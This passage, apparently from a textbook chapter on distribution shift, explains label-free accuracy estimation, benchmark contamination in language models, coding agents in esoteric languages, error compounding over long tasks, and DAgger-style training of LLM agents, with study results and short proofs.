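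For each OOD test, they fitted a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. The residual is the actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. If models with 85% ID accuracy usually score 70% on a test, a version with the same ID accuracy that scores 74% has a residual of +4 points. The partial correlation between two OOD tests is the correlation between their residuals. A positive value means that versions that do better than predicted on one test also tend to do better than predicted on the other.

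No general pattern emerged. Some pairs of tests had a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not grow consistently with model size, and neither training dataset gave clearly stronger ones. The final accuracies of the largest models, trained on 128 SNLI examples, also differed widely between tests:

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
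|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Guessing would score 50%. Someone who tested only on SciTail would choose OPT, but testing only on PAWS would show that OPT had learned nothing useful for that test.

This result is compatible with accuracy on the line. If ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly, the residuals are tiny and mostly noise, so they need not be related to each other. The partial correlations were also calculated across versions of one model during short training runs, with three runs per model, while Miller and colleagues compared thousands of different models. Boglioni and colleagues studied a single task and could not determine whether the language models had seen some of the test data during pretraining. Their results still give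 developers good reason to test on several shifts before calling a model robust.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Developers often have plenty of inputs from deployment but no labels for them. If accuracy on the line holds, they could predict a model's deployment accuracy from its ID accuracy, but finding the line normally requires deployment labels. In 2022, Baek and colleagues proposed a method based on how often two networks give the same answer, which can be measured without labels.

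They found that when neural networks show accuracy on the line, the agreement between pairs of networks also follows a line on the probit scale, with almost the same slope and intercept. Developers can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Train several networks on data from P.
2. Measure the agreement of each pair on held-out data from P and on unlabelled deployment inputs.
3. Fit a line to these agreements on the probit scale.
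4. Use the line to convert each network's ID accuracy into an estimate of its deployment accuracy.

Suppose the developers of the roadside camera train several networks. One pair agrees on 97% of held-out images and 88.9% of deployment images, and another pair on 99% and 95.2%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −0.65. The original classifier has an ID accuracy of 98.42%, or 2.15 on this scale, so its estimated deployment accuracy is Φ(1.49), or 93.2%. This matches the true error rate of 6.8%.

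The method fails if the networks make the same mistakes. If they all miss the same pedestrians at night, they will agree on "no pedestrian", so their agreement will hardly fall in deployment. The fitted line would then put the classifier's accuracy at about 98%. The method can fail in the same way if the networks all rely on a spurious feature, because they will keep agreeing after it becomes misleading.

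Agreement is also less informative when the networks are too similar. In 2024, Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned networks from a single pretrained model. They found that agreement reliably matched the line for accuracy when each network started with a different random output layer, but not when they changed the order of the training examples or used different subsets of them. According to Baek and colleagues, the match between agreement and accuracy also appears to be specific to neural networks, whereas accuracy on the line holds for many other classifiers.

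Another approach estimates deployment accuracy from the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues (2022) choose a threshold so that the share of held-out images from P with confidence above it equals the ID accuracy. Their estimate is the share of deployment images above the same threshold. In their experiments, it was two to four times as accurate as estimates from earlier methods. The method relies on confidence having a similar relation to accuracy before and after the shift, which is not the case if the model becomes confidently wrong.

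Every method needs assumptions of this kind, for the same reason as in the impossibility results described earlier. On the tumour images, models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% to 95%, so an estimate based on ID accuracy and one common line must be wrong by at least 22 points for some of them. Labelling even a small random sample from deployment is safer. With 500 labelled images, the standard error of the accuracy estimate for the roadside camera would be about 1.1 points, whatever caused the shift.

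## Language models and agents outside their training data

Comparing ID with OOD accuracy requires knowing the training distribution. Large language models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers rarely publish this text, whereas anyone can look through CIFAR-10's training images. When a language model answers a question correctly, outsiders therefore often can't tell whether it worked out the answer or learned it from that text.

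### What counts as out of distribution

Language models also have several training distributions, because developers train them in stages. They first pretrain the model on general text, then fine-tune it on instructions with good responses, and often train it further on people's preferences between answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that an input may be familiar from one stage but new to another. A programming question in an unusual format might resemble a lot of pretraining text but nothing in the instruction data. The model may then answer badly because it fails to follow the instruction, even if it has the necessary knowledge of programming.

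Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a small model on text they know well. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain practically no typos, so any typo is out of distribution for their model. The researchers broke down the model's internal activity into separate features and found that nearly 30% more features were active when every word had a typo than when the text was clean.

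They then added typos to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested larger models. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. But the web is full of typos, so it is unknown how much these questions differed from the larger models' training data.

### Programs at a known distance from the training data

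Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, created a small set of programs in which they could measure how far each test case was from the training data. The programs are formulas built from one input x, the four arithmetic operations and five functions, including sine and logarithm. They listed about 7 million of these programs, each with at most six operations. A network receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a program that reproduces them all.

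They measured distance in two ways, by comparing the programs' behaviour (the shapes of their graphs) and by comparing the structure of their code. For example, x × x and exp(log(x) + log(x)) have the same graph for positive inputs but different structures.

The first experiment changed only how often different programs occurred. The researchers trained networks on a million programs spread evenly over structures, over behaviours or over both, and drew test programs in the same three ways. The table gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt:

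| Training programs varied in | Test programs varied in both | Test programs varied in behaviour | Test programs varied in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Behaviour | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Both | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

Varying only behaviour gave the best score on any one test but about 10% on the other two, while varying both structure and behaviour gave about 19% on all three. Voigt and colleagues emphasise the improvement from 10% to 19%, but that compares varying both with the weakest alternative. The network trained on varied structures alone scored 15.5% and 13.2% on the two tests that did not match its training.

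The second experiment tested new kinds of program. The researchers trained networks only on the 80% of programs closest to the centre of the collection, then tested them on new programs from this inner region and from the outer 20%. When the regions were defined by behaviour, the networks solved 13.1% of programs in both. When they were defined by structure, the networks solved 18.8% in the inner region and 13.0% in the outer one, a relative drop of about 30%. Larger networks did better in both regions, but the gap for new structures remained. The outer programs may simply be harder, which could explain part of the gap, but the experiment did not test this by training a network on them.

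Voigt and colleagues found that when the test distribution differed from the training distribution, the problems their networks solved were on average closer to the training programs than the ones they failed. They suggest that large language models score well on coding benchmarks partly because their training data are so extensive that almost any benchmark problem is close to something in them. This remains a conjecture about larger models, because the networks in the study had at most eight layers and wrote programs without intermediate reasoning.

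### Benchmark contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers, and we can't tell this from generalisation by looking at the score. This is the same problem as leakage through random splits, except that developers who train on much of the web may not know it has happened.

One way to detect contamination is to test models on new problems similar to those in the benchmark. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school maths problems. They had people write over a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty, called GSM1k. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The strongest models of the time showed hardly any gap, so the new problems were probably not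 much harder. That makes the result easier to interpret than the ImageNet result, where every model did worse on the new images.

Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to their subject indirectly, six models' accuracy fell by an average of 7 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Indirect wording can also make a question harder for a model that has never seen it, so contamination may not explain the whole drop.

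Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, usually by searching for shared strings of text. These searches miss training examples that pose the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such examples in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3, covering 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data. They found at least one equivalent problem for every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming competition site. All the standard filters combined would have removed only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates and 10.9% of the CodeForces ones.

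Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the training half and the unseen half. Memorising particular answers cannot explain the gain on the unseen half. The two halves are samples from the same narrow distribution, so learning from one helps with the other, as i.i.d. theory predicts. Accuracy on a benchmark's unseen questions therefore can't show whether a model has learned to reason more generally.

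Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles did not improve, but this was a weak test because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on them (28% against 24%). Fine-tuning on training texts that were similar to MuSR questions but did not pose the same problems barely changed the MuSR score. When the researchers mixed in reworded questions at the rate they had estimated for real training data, about 4 in 10,000 examples, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

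*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave four base models (models after pretraining but before instruction training) a few solved examples and a new question from each of 20 benchmarks, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other test questions word for word, with the correct answers, though none of these were in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

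The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, counting every reproduced question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Reproduced questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last. Its GSM8K score drops from 91% to 17%. The adjusted score is too low, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the questions it reproduced without having seen them. The test can also miss contamination, since a model may have learned from a question without being able to reproduce it.

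The same researchers repeated two studies of agents, models that work through a task by running commands and editing files. In one, small changes to 89 familiar coding tasks lowered the success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0% and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. In the other, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output on 9 of 63 tasks included rules from the hidden tests that neither its instructions nor its earlier work had revealed, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In the original study, the model kept following such a rule after the researchers had changed the task to contradict it.

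### Unfamiliar programming languages

Sharma and Chopra chose languages that are rare in training data, instead of searching for contamination. EsoLang-Bench, released in March 2026, poses 80 short programming problems in five esoteric languages, invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck programs use only eight different symbols, while Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has about 340 times as many projects tagged Python as Brainfuck, and about 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare.

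The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was GPT-5.4's 11.2% on Befunge-98. Giving the models three worked examples hardly helped, and no model solved a problem in these languages above the easiest of four difficulty levels. This looked like strong evidence that the models' programming skill did not extend beyond familiar languages.

In June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported very different results on four of the five languages. Each model worked as an agent that could write files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87%. Weaker agents still did poorly. Kimi K2.5 solved only 11%, although it scored within three points of Opus on a standard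 benchmark of real software bugs.

The strongest agents often avoided writing directly in the hardest languages. For Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs that generated the code, which made much of the task familiar. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 of 80 Brainfuck problems solved to 29, and Opus from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 still solved far more than the 5 it had solved in March, when it could revise its program at most five times. The March scores therefore reflected how little the models could experiment as well as how unfamiliar the languages were.

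Describing the Python strategy to weaker agents barely helped, but giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 a library of working helper code that contained no solutions raised its Brainfuck score from 12 to 64. Apparently, the weaker agents could not build the parts the strategy required, even when they knew the idea.

### New tasks made of familiar steps

A task can be new even when every step in it is familiar. A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German without examples of that pair. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) studies when this works for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

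Suppose a task has T steps, each of which adds k tokens, and the model always writes the token it considers most likely. Let Rᵢ be its average loss on step i when all the earlier steps are correct. The loss on each token is −ln(probability of the correct token), capped at B, and the loss on a step is the average over its tokens. Liang and colleagues prove that

risk on the whole task ≤ (Bk / ln 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

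The proof looks at the first mistake:

1. Before the first mistake, every step is correct, so the model makes that mistake on a correct input. Rᵢ already measures how well it does on such inputs.
2. If the model writes a wrong token, it must have given the correct one a probability of at most ½. The loss on that token is at least ln 2, so the loss on the step is at least (ln 2)/k.
3. The probability of a first mistake at step i is therefore at most Rᵢk / ln 2. Adding these probabilities limits the chance that any step goes wrong, and the final loss is never more than B.

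The bound requires no examples of the complete task, and the factor in front of the sum does not depend on T. But the bound can be very loose. With 20 tokens per step, it is informative only if the step losses add up to less than (ln 2)/20, or about 0.035. For nine steps, the average loss per step would have to be below 0.004.

Developers can only estimate the step losses, so there is also a sampling error. With n independent examples of each step, treating the steps separately makes this error grow in proportion to the number of steps, T. Because one model handles all the steps, Liang and colleagues can pool the examples, which reduces the growth to √T. If the total number of examples is fixed, however, longer tasks leave fewer for each step, and the error again grows in proportion to T.

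Their main experiment used short sequences of six symbols and five operations, such as reversing a sequence or duplicating part of it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to apply a given list of operations in order. The training sets contained about the same total number of steps:

| Training tasks | Writes out steps? | 3-step tasks | 5-step tasks | 7-step tasks | 9-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
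| 1 step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Writing out the steps made a large difference, but the model's accuracy per step fell in longer tasks. If the model trained on single steps had made independent errors at a constant rate, its 91.8% accuracy on three-step tasks would imply 0.918³, or 77%, on nine-step tasks, but the actual figure was 22%. Longer tasks begin with longer lists of remaining operations, which never occur in single-step training, so the individual steps were also out of distribution and the simple form of the theorem did not apply. Liang and colleagues give a second version with an extra term for such shifts.

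The model also needs to carry forward all the information that the next step requires. When the researchers removed the list of remaining operations from the start of each written step, average accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 85% to 68%. In the original format, the experiment told the model which operations to apply, but in most real tasks a model also has to find the right steps.

### When errors compound

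The theorem treats a task as failed after the first mistake, but the effect of a mistake depends on what the model does next. Suppose a network learns to steer a car by imitating a good driver. The driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the demonstrations contain few examples of steering back. If the network makes a small error, the car reaches a position unlike those in the training data, where the network is more likely to make another error. P consists of the situations the driver reaches, and Q of those the network reaches. As in performative prediction, Q depends on the model, but here the shift occurs within a single task.

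Suppose the learner has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps. If it recovers from every mistake immediately, the expected number of bad steps is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If it never recovers, step t is bad whenever a mistake has occurred at or before it, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding these up gives

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) = 100 − 99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

The number of steps also matters more when there is no recovery from mistakes. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a mistake, going from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected number of bad steps from 4.9 to 18.8, almost four times as many. With immediate recovery, the expected number only doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2.

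Ross and Bagnell gave the general worst case in 2010. If the learner's error rate on the teacher's situations, averaged over T steps, is ε, the probability that it ever leaves the teacher's path is at most Tε. Leaving the path can cause at most T bad steps, so the expected number is at most T²ε. In the example, this is 100 instead of 37. A learner that always makes a mistake at the first step and never recovers reaches this bound, since one wrong step in 100 is also an average error rate of 1%.

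### Corrections on the learner's own path

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the teacher's advice in situations that the learner itself reaches. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describe the procedure:

1. Let the teacher and the learner share control, with the teacher choosing each action with probability β.
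2. In every situation they reach, record what the teacher would do, whoever actually acted.
3. Add these records to all the earlier ones and retrain the learner.
4. Repeat with a smaller β, so that the learner gradually takes over.

The error rate now applies to the situations the learner meets. If it is ε, the expected number of mistakes in T steps is Tε, however the mistakes affect later situations. If the teacher could recover from any single mistake with at most u bad steps, the total is at most about uTε bad steps. With u = 3, the example gives 3 bad steps. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the worst case is again T²ε.

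Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that the growth with length can disappear even with fixed demonstrations. A simple case uses the earlier argument for finite classes. Suppose the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, and one of N candidate models copies it exactly. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with the teacher at every step of n independent demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate departs from the teacher's path in at most a share

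[ln N + ln(1/δ)] / n

of new tasks. If the total reward for a task is always between 0 and R, the expected loss is at most R times this share. For models of 8,000 bits, 111,000 demonstrations limit the share to 5% with 95% confidence, whether a task has ten steps or ten thousand. Longer tasks offer more opportunities for mistakes, but longer demonstrations also rule out more of the wrong candidates.

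The loss stays independent of the task's length, T, only if the total reward does not grow with T and the learner uses the same rule at every step. If every bad step loses one point, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T. A separate rule for each step would make ln N grow with T. Foster and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the candidates, corrections like DAgger's cannot improve on their result. Both results assume that some candidate copies the teacher exactly. That may not be true when a small model imitates a much larger one, so they do not rule out a benefit from corrections in that case.

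### Error over long tasks

If a language model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a task of t steps with probability pᵗ. The longest task it completes at least half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 for p = 99% and 693 for p = 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small improvements in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks.

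One experiment tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a deliberately simple task. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common words. At each turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half the runs. If it had stayed 99% accurate on every turn, 86% of the runs would have had no mistakes by that point.

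One experiment tested why accuracy fell by replacing the model's earlier answers with versions containing a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate on long text without errors, but errors in the text still made them less accurate. This may happen because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way also continues a pattern of mistakes.

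Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when all the earlier answers were wrong. They may do better because their training rewards correct answers, or because they work out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns from the text also reduced the problem for models without such reasoning.

In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. Both models date from 2025. An agent that can run a program would not need to add the numbers itself.

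### Training agents on their own attempts

Li and colleagues compared ways of training small language models to fix real software bugs. The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model specialised in programming. The table gives the share of 466 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, that each student fixed:

| Further training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
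|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Own attempts, rewarded only for the final result | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| The teacher's successful demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Own attempts, compared with the teacher token by token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, with student and teacher taking turns at random | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger outperformed fixed demonstrations by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger. The evidence is moderately strong, because each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of bugs alone, and the improvement in both students strengthens the evidence. The second row is not a fair comparison because that method trained on only 293 tasks, while the others had up to 2,338. All these students scored far below the best agents of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which Sharma and colleagues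 list at 79.6% on the same benchmark.

Training on the student's own attempts alone did not produce most of the gain. A weak student often gets stuck early, so the teacher's feedback covers situations where the student is unlikely to succeed. In DAgger, the teacher takes some of the turns, so more attempts reach the later stages of a task. After about 3,000 training examples, the small student trained only on its own attempts fixed 13% of a 100-bug subset, while the one trained with DAgger fixed 20%.

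The researchers also measured how much the students' choices differed from the teacher's in situations the students had reached themselves. With fixed demonstrations, this difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. Further training on the fixed demonstrations apparently made the student worse at imitating the teacher in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

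Asking a teacher for advice at every step is harder when training a language-model agent than when training a self-driving car. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points out that it may take many steps to find out whether an action such as editing a file was right, and that the teacher also makes mistakes. Its method finds the first error in the student's attempt, lets training start from there, and filters out the teacher's errors.

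If the teacher takes over partway through an attempt, it doesn't have to advise the student at every step. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a version in which the teacher takes over at a random turn, so it shows how to continue from many different situations the student has created. After that, however, the situations are no longer ones the student would have reached, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't fully apply.
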